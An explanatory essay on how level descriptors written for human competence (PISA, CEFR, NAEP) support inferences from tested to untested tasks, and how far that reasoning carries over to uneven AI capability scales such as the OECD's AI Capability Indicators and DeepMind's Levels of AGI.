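# Uneven AI capability profiles and level descriptors written for human competence

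## What is a level descriptor, and what is passing its tasks taken to show?

A level descriptor is a written statement of what a test taker at a given level knows and can do. Schools and language examiners use descriptors to explain scores that would mean little to most parents or employers. A score of 415 points in science, for example, might be described as being able to explain an everyday phenomenon. A descriptor nearly always covers far more than a test can, so examiners set a sample of tasks and take a pass to show that the person can also do the rest. This inference is reliable, to the extent that it is, because skills of the same level tend to occur together in the same person.

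Researchers and public bodies have begun to place AI systems on scales of this kind. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has built five-level scales for AI, drawing partly on its experience of running the best-known international school test, as its *From PISA to AI* recounts. But AI systems can do things that most people find hard and fail at things that most people find easy, so passing the sampled tasks may be little evidence of how a system would do on the others. The strength of that evidence depends on how the inference works for people.

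### Two scales written for people

The school test is PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which examines 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. In the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the science scale runs from Level 1b up to Level 6. Level 2 starts at 410 points, and the OECD treats it as the baseline a young person needs to take part in society. The Level 2 descriptor lists seven things a student can do, including "give a simple scientific explanation of an everyday phenomenon", evaluate simple designs for an enquiry, interpret simple relationships in data (including outliers) and judge the credibility of a source by a basic criterion such as expertise. Each of the seven is a component, meaning a separate skill or type of task that the descriptor names or implies.

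The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, or CEFR, serves the same purpose for language learners, with levels from A1 (beginner) to C2. A learner at B1, two levels above A1, can deal with most situations likely to arise while travelling where the language is spoken. The Council of Europe, which publishes the framework, uses the ability to communicate in real life as the criterion for assessment. B1 therefore describes what a learner can do in places such as ticket counters and hotel desks, even though the exam is held elsewhere.

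PISA's term "proficiency scale" also implies an inference beyond the test itself. The OECD's *Proficiency Scale Construction* (2014), a chapter of the technical report on PISA 2012, explains that the scales are called "proficiency scales" instead of "performance scales" because they report what students typically know and can do, whereas a performance scale would report what the tested students did on one occasion.

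### How tasks and a cut score come to stand behind the words

Placing a student at Level 2 requires the descriptor, a task suite (the set of tasks given) and a cut score (the lowest score that counts as reaching the level).

PISA finalizes the wording of its level descriptors after students have taken the tasks. Experts first decide what the scale should measure, assign each task to it, and write down the skills that each task requires. Where a task allows partial credit, they do this for each step of credit. A field trial then shows how hard the tasks are for students. For mathematics in PISA 2012, the trial had 290 tasks and the main survey had 150. The experts order the tasks by difficulty, compare that order with their notes on skills, and look for clusters of skills at different points on the scale. They draft the descriptors from these clusters and revise them using data from the main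 survey.

In other programmes, experts write the descriptors first, and a panel then looks for the score that best separates test takers who fit one description from those who fit the next. The CEFR's descriptors are even less closely tied to tasks, because they belong to no particular test and each examination board has to work out how its own papers relate to them.

Both procedures measure difficulty on people. PISA estimates how hard a task is from the proportion of students who get it right, allowing for how able those students are. A population's difficulty order is the ranking of tasks from easy to hard for that population, and it may not be the same for another population.

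The OECD says that the skills form a continuum without natural breaks, and that using cut scores to divide it into levels is "essentially arbitrary", though useful for discussing results. It does impose one requirement, which is that students at a level should be more likely than not to succeed at its tasks.

Level descriptors are much broader than the tasks used to test them. The chapter includes a map of the tasks that the OECD released from the 2012 mathematics survey. Four entries on it are in the Level 6 range: a question on the geometry of a revolving door, one on fuel and equipment costs for a ship, one on a cyclist's average speed, and the full-credit answer to an area calculation for a garage. The complete survey had more, but in the Level 6 descriptor the OECD credits students with advanced mathematical thinking and reasoning, and with using their knowledge in relatively non-standard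 contexts. A great many tasks fit that description. Those in the suite are the descriptor's covered tasks, and the rest are its uncovered tasks.

### From a score to a level

The step from passing the covered tasks to having the whole level, uncovered tasks included, is the level inference. The psychometrician Michael Kane developed a widely used way of taking such steps apart. On his argument-based approach to validity, a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself. What needs defending is a particular reading of its scores, and the defence takes the form of a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. Suppose a student gets 415 points in PISA science. (PISA reports on populations and does not grade individual pupils, so the student is only an illustration.) The chain would run like this:

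1. Scoring: a marking rule turns the student's answers into 415 points.
2. Generalisation: the student would have done about as well on a different set of questions of the same sort, with other graphs and other everyday phenomena.
3. Extrapolation: the result carries over to the rest of the domain, including kinds of task that the suite lacked and situations outside any test, such as deciding whether to believe a health claim on a website.
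4. Decision: somebody acts on the result. The OECD counts students below Level 2 as "low performers". In mathematics and reading the cut has an official use as well: the OECD's *What can students do in mathematics, reading and science?* notes that Level 2 serves as the minimum proficiency in monitoring one of the United Nations' development goals.

The level inference includes both generalisation and extrapolation, and extrapolation is much harder to check. To check generalisation, a tester can write more questions of the same sort and see whether the scores agree. The only direct way to check extrapolation is to watch test takers attempt the tasks that the test left out, and if that were practical, those tasks would probably have been in the test. So testers mostly rely on what they know about people.

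Inferring a person's level from the tasks they pass relies on two premises. The first is that test takers share a difficulty order, so what is hard for one is generally hard for another. This lets an examiner infer from a pass on a hard task that the person could also do easier tasks that were never set. The second is skill co-occurrence, which means that skills assigned to the same level tend to be present together in the same test taker. This lets an examiner infer, for example, that someone who can read a graph can also judge a source, since both skills belong to Level 2.

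### The ideal case, and the realistic one

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described a kind of scale on which the downward reasoning never fails. Four PISA mathematics tasks that the OECD has released will do for an example. Task A shows four rows of red and blue triangles and asks what percentage are blue (Level 1a). In task B the student has to work out the percentage for five rows, the fifth of which is not shown (Level 2). Task C requires picking out three planets from a table of distances to match a model (Level 3). In task D the student has a spreadsheet of forest cover in 15 countries and must find the two countries whose figures changed most between one five-year period and the next (Level 6). Now suppose, as no real class would bear out, that these tasks form a perfect Guttman scale. Then every student shows one of five patterns:

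| Tasks passed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 1 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Four tasks with two outcomes each allow 16 patterns, and 11 of them never occur. The hardest task a student passes therefore determines the student's results on all the others. An examiner who sees a student pass D knows the results on A, B and C without setting them. If a fifth task tests a quite different skill but belongs to the same scale, and exactly as many students pass it as pass D, they must be the same students. If skills co-occurred like this without exception, the level inference would be certain.

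Real students sometimes slip on easy tasks and get lucky on hard ones. Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind PISA, allows for this by replacing Guttman's certainties with probabilities, while still placing tasks and test takers on a single line. The further a student is above a task on that line, the more likely a correct answer is. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of success equals the student's ability minus the task's difficulty, and the unit of the scale is the logit. The OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices from the student context*, which covers PISA 2022, describes a model with a second number for each task, its discrimination, which measures how steeply the probability of success rises with proficiency. If every task discriminated ideally, almost nobody below a task's difficulty would succeed at it and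 almost everybody above it would, so the tasks would again form a Guttman scale.

In PISA, students at a level are much less likely to succeed on its tasks than the word "can" in a descriptor suggests. In 2012 the OECD placed each student at the point on the scale where the chance of success on a task of matching difficulty is 62%, and it used a width of 0.8 logits to illustrate its levels. A student who has only just reached a level then has a 62% chance on its easiest tasks and about 42% on its hardest, and averages about 52% across the level. A student at the top of the level averages about 70%. The OECD used 62% because, with levels of roughly this width, it ensures that even the weakest student at a level can expect to get half the tasks right.

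Level 6 has no upper limit, so the chances of success there can be much lower. The published cut score and task difficulties imply that a student who barely reaches Level 6 has about a 15% chance of correctly answering the revolving-door question, the hardest on the map. Even people, then, can be "at" a level and still fail many of its tasks.

In the Rasch model, a student's chance of passing a task depends only on the difference between the student's ability and the task's difficulty. A student is equally likely to pass two equally difficult tasks, even if one is about outliers and the other is about the credibility of sources. The failures of a student near the bottom of Level 2 in science should therefore be spread across the seven components. If they were all in two components, the student could get the same score, but the description would be false of that student.

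The OECD does check the assumption that one scale is enough. It inspects how well each task fits the model after the field trial, corrects or drops some of those that cause problems, and reports that students' results on the subscales within a subject usually correlate highly. This is sensible practice. It also means that the good fit is partly a product of selection, because some tasks that broke the pattern for 15-year-olds never reached the main survey. (How far the two premises hold for people more generally is an empirical question, with more than a century of data on it.)

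### Where "jagged" comes from

The usual word for AI systems that do not fit this picture is "jagged". O'Toole (2026) traced its history in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and their co-authors posted a paper on a field experiment with knowledge workers, in which they wrote of a "jagged technological frontier". They suggested that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" to describe the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with very simple ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick pointed him to the earlier paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across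 it.

The two usages differ slightly, and each challenges a different one of the two premises. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors meant that a system can do one of two tasks that look equally hard but not the other, so skill co-occurrence fails. Karpathy meant that a system can do a hard task and fail an easy one, which reverses the difficulty order.

Both usages assume a human sense of difficulty. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They point out that no single person is equally good at everything, and that even the average of a large group has peaks and valleys. They therefore compare a model with a human group task by task, and count the model as smooth if its peaks and valleys resemble the human ones. They also condense the comparison into a single number, a jaggedness index. In this sense,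 a jagged profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from that of a human reference group, so an uneven profile can still be smooth.

The choice of group therefore matters a great deal, as the worked example in the same paper shows. Morris and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. But the mathematics average is for human experts. Compared with ordinary adults, the same model would presumably have a far higher peak in mathematics and a more jagged profile.

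People's abilities on the human scales are uneven too. The Council of Europe describes the competence of people who use several languages as uneven, since their resources in one language may be very different in nature from their resources in another. In PISA 2025, Belgium and Czechia have the same average in science, 490 points, but Belgian students scored 12 points higher than Czech students in evaluating scientific information and 9 points lower in explaining phenomena. These national averages hide most of the unevenness within individual students, and the gaps are small compared with the 258 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of students across OECD countries.

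A scale like PISA's allows for some unevenness of this sort. Its task difficulties are calculated from the answers of 15-year-olds, including those with uneven skills, and being at a level implies only a fairly modest probability of answering its tasks correctly. The scale does not allow for larger gaps in the same way. One of the easiest questions on the 2012 map only requires reading a value off a bar graph. Under the model, a student whose ability matches the difficulty of the revolving-door question has about a one in a thousand chance of getting the bar graph question wrong. That estimate is based on how 15-year-olds answered, and it gives no reason to expect the same of a test taker whose skills developed differently.

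## How well does the inference hold for people?

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with how well the same children could tell musical pitches apart. Children who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, even when the two seemed unrelated. Psychologists have since found that, in nearly every set of mental tests, scores on the different tests all correlate positively across a population, a pattern they call the positive manifold. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of several hundred data sets. He found clusters of closely related abilities, such as memory and spatial ability, and above them a general factor connected with them all.

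Correlations between tests of quite different content are usually moderate, which limits how much an examiner can infer from one skill about another. Suppose two skills correlate at 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and that scores follow the usual bell curve. Two-thirds of the people in the top half on one skill will also be in the top half on the other, compared with half if the skills were unrelated. The share is about 80% at a correlation of 0.8 and about 56% at 0.2. Skills do tend to occur together in people, but at a correlation of 0.5, an examiner who assumed that everyone in the top half on one skill was also in the top half on a second, untested skill would be wrong for one person in three.

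### Why people's skills go together

Spearman's own explanation was that a common ability contributes to every mental task. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that skills can reinforce each other as a child develops, so no common ability is needed. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. A third explanation is schooling. The syllabus puts fractions before algebra, so a pupil who can do algebra has usually studied fractions too.

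These three explanations are compatible, and all predict positive correlations, so those correlations alone cannot distinguish them. But they have different implications for when the level inference should fail. If schooling is the main cause of the correlations, the inference should be weakest for people who learned their skills in an unusual way. For example, someone who grew up speaking Polish at home in Chicago may talk fluently but hardly be able to write a letter, while someone who learned it from books may have the opposite problem. The CEFR allows for this by having separate descriptors for activities such as reading and speaking, so a learner can be at B2 in one and A2 in the other.

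Even strong general ability would not give a person any particular skill. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman explains in *Abilities and skills* that intelligence tests can help predict who will succeed in a course of study or training, but do not show whether somebody is good at physics or plumbing now. A level descriptor is a claim about what a person can do now, so the positive manifold is a less useful guide than how well a result on one task predicts a result on another in the same field.

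### One practical task predicts another poorly

In the early 1990s, American school reformers wanted tests built around practical work. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, examined how dependable scores from such tests were. In one of their data sets, fifth- and sixth-graders tested which of three paper towels absorbs the most water, used batteries and bulbs to work out what was inside six sealed boxes, and ran experiments on whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places. Another data set covered members of the armed forces doing parts of their jobs, such as reading engine gauges or setting up a helicopter landing zone.

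Scores varied partly because some people do better overall and partly because some tasks are harder for everyone. Differences between raters were negligible, so one well-trained rater might be enough. The largest source of variation in every data set was the person-by-task interaction, in which one pupil does well on the towels task and badly on the bugs task, while another does the reverse.

| Test takers | Share of variation due to person-by-task interaction | Tasks needed for a dependable score |
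|---|---|---|
| 50 pupils, science investigations | 82% | 23 |
| 105 pupils, mathematics | 49% | 15 |
| 120 pupils, California science assessment | 48% | 8 |
| 26 Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 17 |
| 150 Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 35 |

"Dependable" here means a generalizability coefficient of about 0.80, so about four-fifths of the variation in people's average scores reflects how they would differ over all tasks of the kind. The coefficient equals P / (P + E/n), where P is the variation between people, E is the error variation on a single task and n is the number of tasks. In the science investigations, a single task gave a coefficient of 0.15, so E was about 5.7 times P. Averaging over 23 tasks reduces the error variation to about a quarter of P, which gives a coefficient of 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. Shavelson and his co-authors put the testing time for the California assessment at two and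 a half hours per pupil.

Some reformers replied that the domain was too broad or that the tasks were not similar enough. Shavelson and his co-authors answered that more similar tasks could be less representative of the field. Similarity did not solve the problem either, since pupils' results varied considerably even across the six sealed boxes, which were versions of the same puzzle.

A better objection is that the tasks a pupil does well on can change over time. When 26 of the pupils did two of the tasks in May and again in October, the person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variation. Another 59% came from pupils who did better on one task in May and on the other in October. *Note on sources of sampling variability in science performance assessments* acknowledges that most studies give each task only once and so cannot separate these two sources of variation. A pupil who failed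 the bugs task may have lacked a skill that the towels task did not require, or may have had the skill and used it badly that day. In either case, a single pass is poor evidence about the next task. Sorting tasks into similar groups and sampling from each would help with missing skills but might not help with bad days.

These 26 pupils were also very similar. They averaged about 4.5 points out of 6 on both tasks, and lasting differences between them accounted for only 4% of the variation. A more mixed group would have given a higher coefficient on the same tasks, because differences among the people who take a test partly determine its dependability.

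The researchers also varied how pupils took the test. All 186 pupils did two of the tasks in four ways: under observation, with a notebook that a rater marked afterwards, on a computer simulation, and through short written questions. Scores from observation and notebooks agreed well, with correlations of 0.84 for the boxes and 0.71 for the bugs, but the average correlation across pairs of methods was only 0.42. This directly checks extrapolation, the link in Kane's chain that testers can seldom examine, and the link was weak here because answering questions about an experiment was poor evidence of being able to do one.

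### Doctors and their cases

Medical educators had run into the same problem earlier. In *Medical Problem Solving*, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978) studied how physicians reach a diagnosis. Experts and novices used much the same strategy, forming a few hypotheses early and testing them, although experts formed better ones sooner. The field was surprised that a doctor's accuracy on one problem was only weakly related to accuracy on the next, with correlations of around 0.1 to 0.3. Elstein called this content specificity, and most people now call it case specificity.

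If the average correlation between cases replaces the single-task coefficient in the formula above, a dependable score needs about 10 cases when that correlation is 0.3 and 36 when it is 0.1. This is close to the range for pupils and riflemen. Nendaz et al. report that earlier research also found positive but weak correlations between how well doctors gather information from a patient, interpret it and reach a diagnosis.

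Medical schools changed their examinations in response. The "long case", in which a candidate spent a long time with a single patient, has largely disappeared. Candidates now typically rotate through stations, each with a different patient or problem, and written papers also cover many cases.

Researchers still dispute what the low correlations mean. *Case Specificity* (2007) raises the possibility that they are an artifact of measurement. Noisy scores correlate weakly even if the skill behind them is perfectly general. If the same ability determined how well a doctor did on every case, but a score on any one case had a reliability of only 0.2, scores on two cases would correlate at 0.2, in the middle of Elstein's range. *How specific is case specificity?* examines how much of the error comes from differences between cases and how much from differences between questions about the same case.

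An examiner needs many cases whether a doctor's scores vary because of noise or because performance is specific to cases, since averaging reduces the effect of both. But the two explanations have different consequences for a level descriptor such as "Can diagnose common conditions". If the skill is general and the scores are noisy, a doctor who does well across 20 stations probably has the skill for other cases too, and the descriptor would be fair. If performance is specific to cases, the 20 stations support an estimate of the proportion of such cases the doctor would handle well, but they do not show which ones, so the descriptor would be true only on average.

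### The dispute over NAEP's levels

The most direct way to check a descriptor is to see whether people at that level can do each thing it lists. Researchers have done this for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students in several subjects. Its Governing Board has reported results by three levels (Basic, Proficient and Advanced) since 1990, and evaluators have argued with the Board about them ever since.

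Sugrue, Novak and colleagues (1995), in *Mapping Test Items to the 1992 NAEP Mathematics Achievement Level Descriptions*, split the descriptors for grades 4, 8 and 12 into 84 components. For each grade, six mathematics educators marked which components each task on the test called for. Nobody told them which level a component came from. The researchers counted a task towards a component if at least four of the six agreed.

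Two of the components were so general that they fitted almost every task. Of the other 82, only 39 had nine or more tasks, and two had none, including the Advanced component about formulating generalizations from examples and counterexamples. For the 39, Sugrue and her co-authors expected at least 65% of students at a component's level to succeed on its typical task, and fewer than half of those one level below. Only 17 components met both criteria.

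The level descriptors sometimes failed by a wide margin to predict what students could do. In grade 8, the Basic level included using fundamental algebraic concepts to solve problems, but 37% of Basic students succeeded on the typical task of this kind. The Advanced level included using number sense to judge whether an answer is reasonable, and 72% of Basic students succeeded on the typical task of that kind.

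These group figures show that the descriptors' writers had misjudged what eighth-graders as a whole find hard, but not that individual students have jagged profiles. Individual eighth-graders could still share the same order of difficulty, in which case moving algebra up a level and number sense down would fix the descriptors. Vague wording also contributed to the problem. One judge reported that telling a "simple" real-world problem from a "routine" one "drove me wild".

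Some evidence supported the Board. Its contractor, ACT, asked 11 panellists to sort the mathematics tasks into levels using the proposed final descriptors, and then looked at how students had done. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) reports that students at each level averaged about 65% correct on the tasks for that level. ACT concluded that the descriptors were reasonably clear and that the cut scores matched them. Both results can be right, because the average over all of a level's tasks may be 65% while some components are far below it. A descriptor that fits the average well would then describe those components badly.

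The official evaluations were mostly unfavourable. The National Research Council's *Grading the Nation's Report Card* (1999) called the process for setting the levels "fundamentally flawed". Panels had to imagine a student on the border between two levels and estimate that student's chance of answering each question correctly, a task earlier evaluators had described as nearly impossible. The Council also cited a mismatch between what students in a score range were supposed to be able to do and what they had done on the test. The levels also depended heavily on judgement. For the 1996 science test, as many as 40 of roughly 190 tasks in a grade moved from one level to another after the Board's committee adjusted the panel's cut scores.

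Mark Musick, the Board's chairman, wanted to know what he was supposed to do about it. "I hope you sense our frustration," he told the Council's researchers (Hoff, 1998, *Research Council Pledges Help in Setting NAEP Levels*). Several measurement specialists, including Kane, published counterarguments to the critics. Defenders also argued that the levels had given the country standards it badly needed, a case that *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* (2021) summarizes. That may well be true, but a level can be a useful goal for schools without its descriptor accurately describing the students who reach it, and NAEP's descriptors began as statements of what students *should* be able to do.

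By 2017 the Board had used data on student performance to revise some of the descriptors. For grade 12 mathematics, researchers had assigned each task on the 2009 test to the level where students averaged at least a 67% chance of success, if the task also separated them well enough from students one level down. The National Academies evaluation reports that 54 of 225 tasks fitted no level, and 38 of those were too hard even for Advanced students. In grade 4 reading, 27% of tasks fitted no level. The evaluation found the Board's procedures well documented but concluded that the descriptors "do not clearly provide accurate and specific information" about students at the cut scores. It recommended keeping the cut scores, to avoid breaking the trend lines, and rewriting the descriptors where necessary.

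Both sides could accept that. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Discussion of Proposed Revised Policy Statement on NAEP Achievement Level Setting* (2018) committed the Board to setting a timetable for regular reviews. NAESP's announcement of the new policy, *National Assessment Governing Board Updates NAEP Achievement Levels*, includes the claim that the evaluation had "solidified the achievement levels' value". This is a generous reading of the evaluation report, which recommended checking the alignment of tasks and descriptors before the levels lost their official "trial" label.

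### What testers rely on besides correlation

Correlations this modest would not be enough on their own to support human testing. Tests also rely on asking many questions. A multiple-choice science test typically has about 40, as Shavelson and colleagues point out, and the practical tests looked worse partly because there was time for so few tasks. But more questions help only with generalisation, and forty written questions about experiments would still not show whether the pupil can run one.

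Testers also learn a good deal about the population from field trials like PISA's, and they can rewrite a descriptor when a whole year group finds algebra harder than expected. These corrections hold as long as the next group resembles the last.

Follow-up studies compare test results with what people do elsewhere. For NAEP, the National Academy of Education had teachers of grades 4 and 8 place their own students at levels by comparing the descriptors with the students' classwork. From this and comparisons with other tests, its evaluators concluded that the cut scores were very high, according to the National Academies. The Board has since looked at how grade 12 scores relate to readiness for college. Such evidence can show that a level is too strict or too lenient, which agreement among the test's own questions cannot show.

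When a wrong inference would have serious consequences, examiners often avoid it by having candidates do the job itself. In the First World War, psychologists developed trade tests to find out which recruits really were mechanics or cooks, and Ackerman notes that the most successful versions required a hands-on demonstration. New York State still examines barbers this way. The exam covers 14 areas of work, and for haircutting, candidates must show they can taper the nape and cut the sideburns, top, back and sides.

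## Which level scales for AI systems borrow from human competence?

No one can watch an AI system do everything that "language" or "problem solving" covers, so organisations that rate AI systems describe levels in words and infer a system's level from a limited set of tasks or from expert judgement. They borrow different things from human competence. The OECD puts the full range of a human ability at the top of its scales, researchers at Google DeepMind use percentiles of skilled adults, and the UK's AI Security Institute grades tasks by the experience a person would need. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, borrows the least, taking only the expectation that success falls as tasks get harder.

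### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025, after five years of work with computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Each scale covers one ability and has five levels, from things AI systems have long been able to do (Level 1) to reproducing every aspect of the human ability (Level 5). The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the scales refer to human abilities because benchmark results mean little to non-experts and AI progress can quickly overtake a benchmark, whereas human abilities stay much the same.

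The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the experts' ratings of the best systems of November 2024:

| Ability | Level | Systems at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision systems |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; AIBO, Sony's robot dog |
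| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and model checkers |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

No single system has this profile. For example, AlphaZero cannot hold a conversation, and GPT-4o cannot pick up a box. PISA tests the same students in more than one subject, so the OECD can check whether those who are good at science are also good at reading. It cannot do this with the nine AI ratings because they describe different systems. Any assumption that skills occur together is therefore within each scale, where a single level groups several skills.

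### Having most of a level

The OECD rates a system at a level only if it consistently and reliably has "most aspects" of that level. On this basis, its experts gave large language models Level 3 in language, though they thought the models were on the threshold between Levels 2 and 3. The short version of the Level 3 descriptor includes "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", while the full version includes only "some forms" of logic and social reasoning. Yet the OECD's commentary on the rating lists an inability to do well-formed analytical reasoning among the models' failings, along with a tendency to make up facts and an inability to keep learning after training. Someone who saw only the number and the short descriptor would expect sound reasoning, which the experts had found missing.

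The social interaction scale has seven dimensions: embodiment, social memory, identity, communication, affective skills, perception and problem solving. If "most" in the rule means at least four of the seven, 64 different combinations qualify for a level, and two systems that each meet four might have only one in common.

GPT-4o and AIBO are both at Level 2 but have different strengths. According to the OECD, GPT-4o has strong social memory but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. AIBO has a body, a basic identity and basic perception, but is worse at solving social problems. The Level 2 descriptor includes combining simple movements to express emotions, which GPT-4o cannot do, and applying past experience to recurring challenges, which is presumably where AIBO struggles. A buyer who knew only that a third system was at Level 2 could not tell which of these it could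 do.

The gap between rating and ability is bigger for AlphaZero. The program reached Level 3 in creativity, which requires valuable, novel and surprising outputs, through efficient and surprising strategies in games such as chess. The examples of Level 3 tasks include winning video games with unexpected strategies, but AlphaZero has no means of attempting two of the others, which are arguing a point successfully in a political debate and composing an installation that combines visual art and music.

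Vision has the most systematic evidence. The scale's developers sampled 120 computer vision applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at Level 2, many at Levels 1 and 3, and only three at Level 4. The developers also collected judgements on 32 component abilities, such as locating objects and analysing motion, from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. These ranged from below Level 1 to Level 4, with a third of them at Level 2. The overall rating of 3 is the highest level at which the developers found robust performance, so it describes the stronger part of the field, and many component abilities are below it.

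The OECD's account of its method supports another reading of the ratings, which would avoid some of this trouble. A rating means that AI can do *all* aspects of an ability up to that level, although any specific system may lack some, because the scales describe the general state of the art. Level 2 in social interaction would then mean that for each component there is some system that can do it, and GPT-4o and AIBO together come closer to that than either does alone. This reading is coherent, but readers would learn little from a rating about what any one system can do. The reading also fits badly with the language rating, where the experts gave Level 3 to models that lacked part of the level.

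### An order taken from AI's own history

PISA's experts ordered tasks by how well 15-year-olds did on them. The OECD ordered its AI scales mostly by what AI systems had and had not achieved, with achievements at the lower levels and remaining problems at the upper ones. According to the OECD, this is indirectly why every rating was 2 or 3. This ordering removes one premise of the level inference for people, because it doesn't require assuming that AI systems find hard what people find hard. The premise that skills occur together remains, because each level still groups several skills and treats them as if they are acquired together.

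Levels ordered by AI's history can also be in the wrong order for a particular kind of AI. In problem solving, Level 2 covers problems that someone has already put into the conventional terms of a field such as engineering, and Level 3 covers problems described in everyday language. Symbolic planners, which work from explicit rules, are at Level 2 and are superhuman at tasks such as logistics planning. Language models can understand problems described in everyday language, which is a Level 3 skill, but the OECD judged them brittle and "more at level 1" in the kinds of problem they could handle. The order fits the planners, but the language models had part of Level 3 without having Level 2.

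The experts did not always agree on the order of abilities either. In the knowledge scale, systems overcome hallucination at Level 5, but the metacognition scale places the critical evaluation of knowledge, which would have much the same effect, at Level 3. The OECD notes this difference and says it may need to harmonise the scales. The language scale lists dialogue as a typical Level 4 task, which is odd because it places ChatGPT at Level 3.

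The metacognition scale adds a complication because its developers rated tasks by how much self-monitoring they require, without reference to either people or AI. At Level 1, a robot has to cook a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and say how long it will take. At Level 5, an assistant has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar and email it to Jason. The email is surely easier for a software agent with access to the computer. The levels describe only each task's metacognitive demands, so a robot could fail the Level 1 task for unrelated reasons, such as dropping the ingredients.

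### The ratings since November 2024

The ratings are now nearly two years old. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, and the project team wrote on Futurium, a European Commission website, that keeping the indicators current was one of its two priorities for the year. As of June 2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed new work based on the indicators but no revised ratings.

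The age of the ratings probably matters most for problem solving. The experts thought that the preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in late 2024, was brittle like other language models. Developers have since worked heavily on reasoning, so some of the ratings are probably too low for current systems. The social interaction rating may be less outdated, since a language model still has no body.

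The OECD has started to use the scales for other purposes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) draws on the beta indicators to define its categories of AI capability. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI capabilities in the nine domains with what different occupations require, and combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap" index. A small gap is supposed to mean that AI is close to the profile the occupation needs, but an occupation is likely to need particular parts of a level. If a job called for Level 2 in social interaction, GPT-4o and AIBO would both appear to meet the requirement, even though they have different abilities.

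### Percentiles of skilled adults

In November 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *Levels of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. Morris and her co-authors wanted to replace the question of whether a system is AGI with a question of degree, so they defined five levels of performance above "No AI":

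| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all people |

"Skilled" refers to the task in question. For English writing, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

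Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and her co-authors classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and Superhuman. They classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as general and Emerging. It could write short essays and simple code at a Competent level but was at the Emerging level on most tasks.

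A narrow rating requires little inference because it covers little beyond the tasks tested, but a general rating covers far more tasks than anyone could test. *Levels of AGI* did not define exactly how broad a general level is, because it left open which tasks should count towards generality and what proportion of them a system must master.

In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues describe a level as a floor of capability with spikes above it. Requiring a level on most tasks can give a different result from requiring it as a floor. For example, a system that is Expert on two tasks, Competent on two and Emerging on a fifth is at least Competent on most of the tasks, but its floor is Emerging.

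The floor is a stronger claim and harder to establish. The lowest result in a test gives only an upper limit on the true floor, because adding another task can lower the minimum but never raise it. Morris and colleagues seem to use the word more loosely. They call the floor a "measurable baseline" that can coexist with "lagging valleys of lower performance", so a system can apparently fall below its floor on some tasks. A level defined this way would give a user a rough idea of a system's overall capability, without guaranteeing how well it performs on any particular untested task.

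In their two-task example, the floor rises while the peak hardly moves. If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top 3% of the human comparison group on the mathematics competition, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was close to the top 1%. On the visual puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at about the 15th percentile and Gemini 3 Pro at about the 68th. If these were the only tasks that counted, and ordinary adults could stand in for skilled ones on the puzzles, the peak would have stayed at Expert while the floor rose from Emerging to Competent. Because the example covers only two tasks, the true floor could be anywhere below that.

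### Tasks graded by years of experience

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, sorts its cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, which it relates to human experience. The tasks include finding vulnerabilities in code and developing malware. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes expert-level tasks as typically requiring "over 10 years of experience" for a human practitioner. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* instead has "up to 10 years", which could include a task that requires only two.

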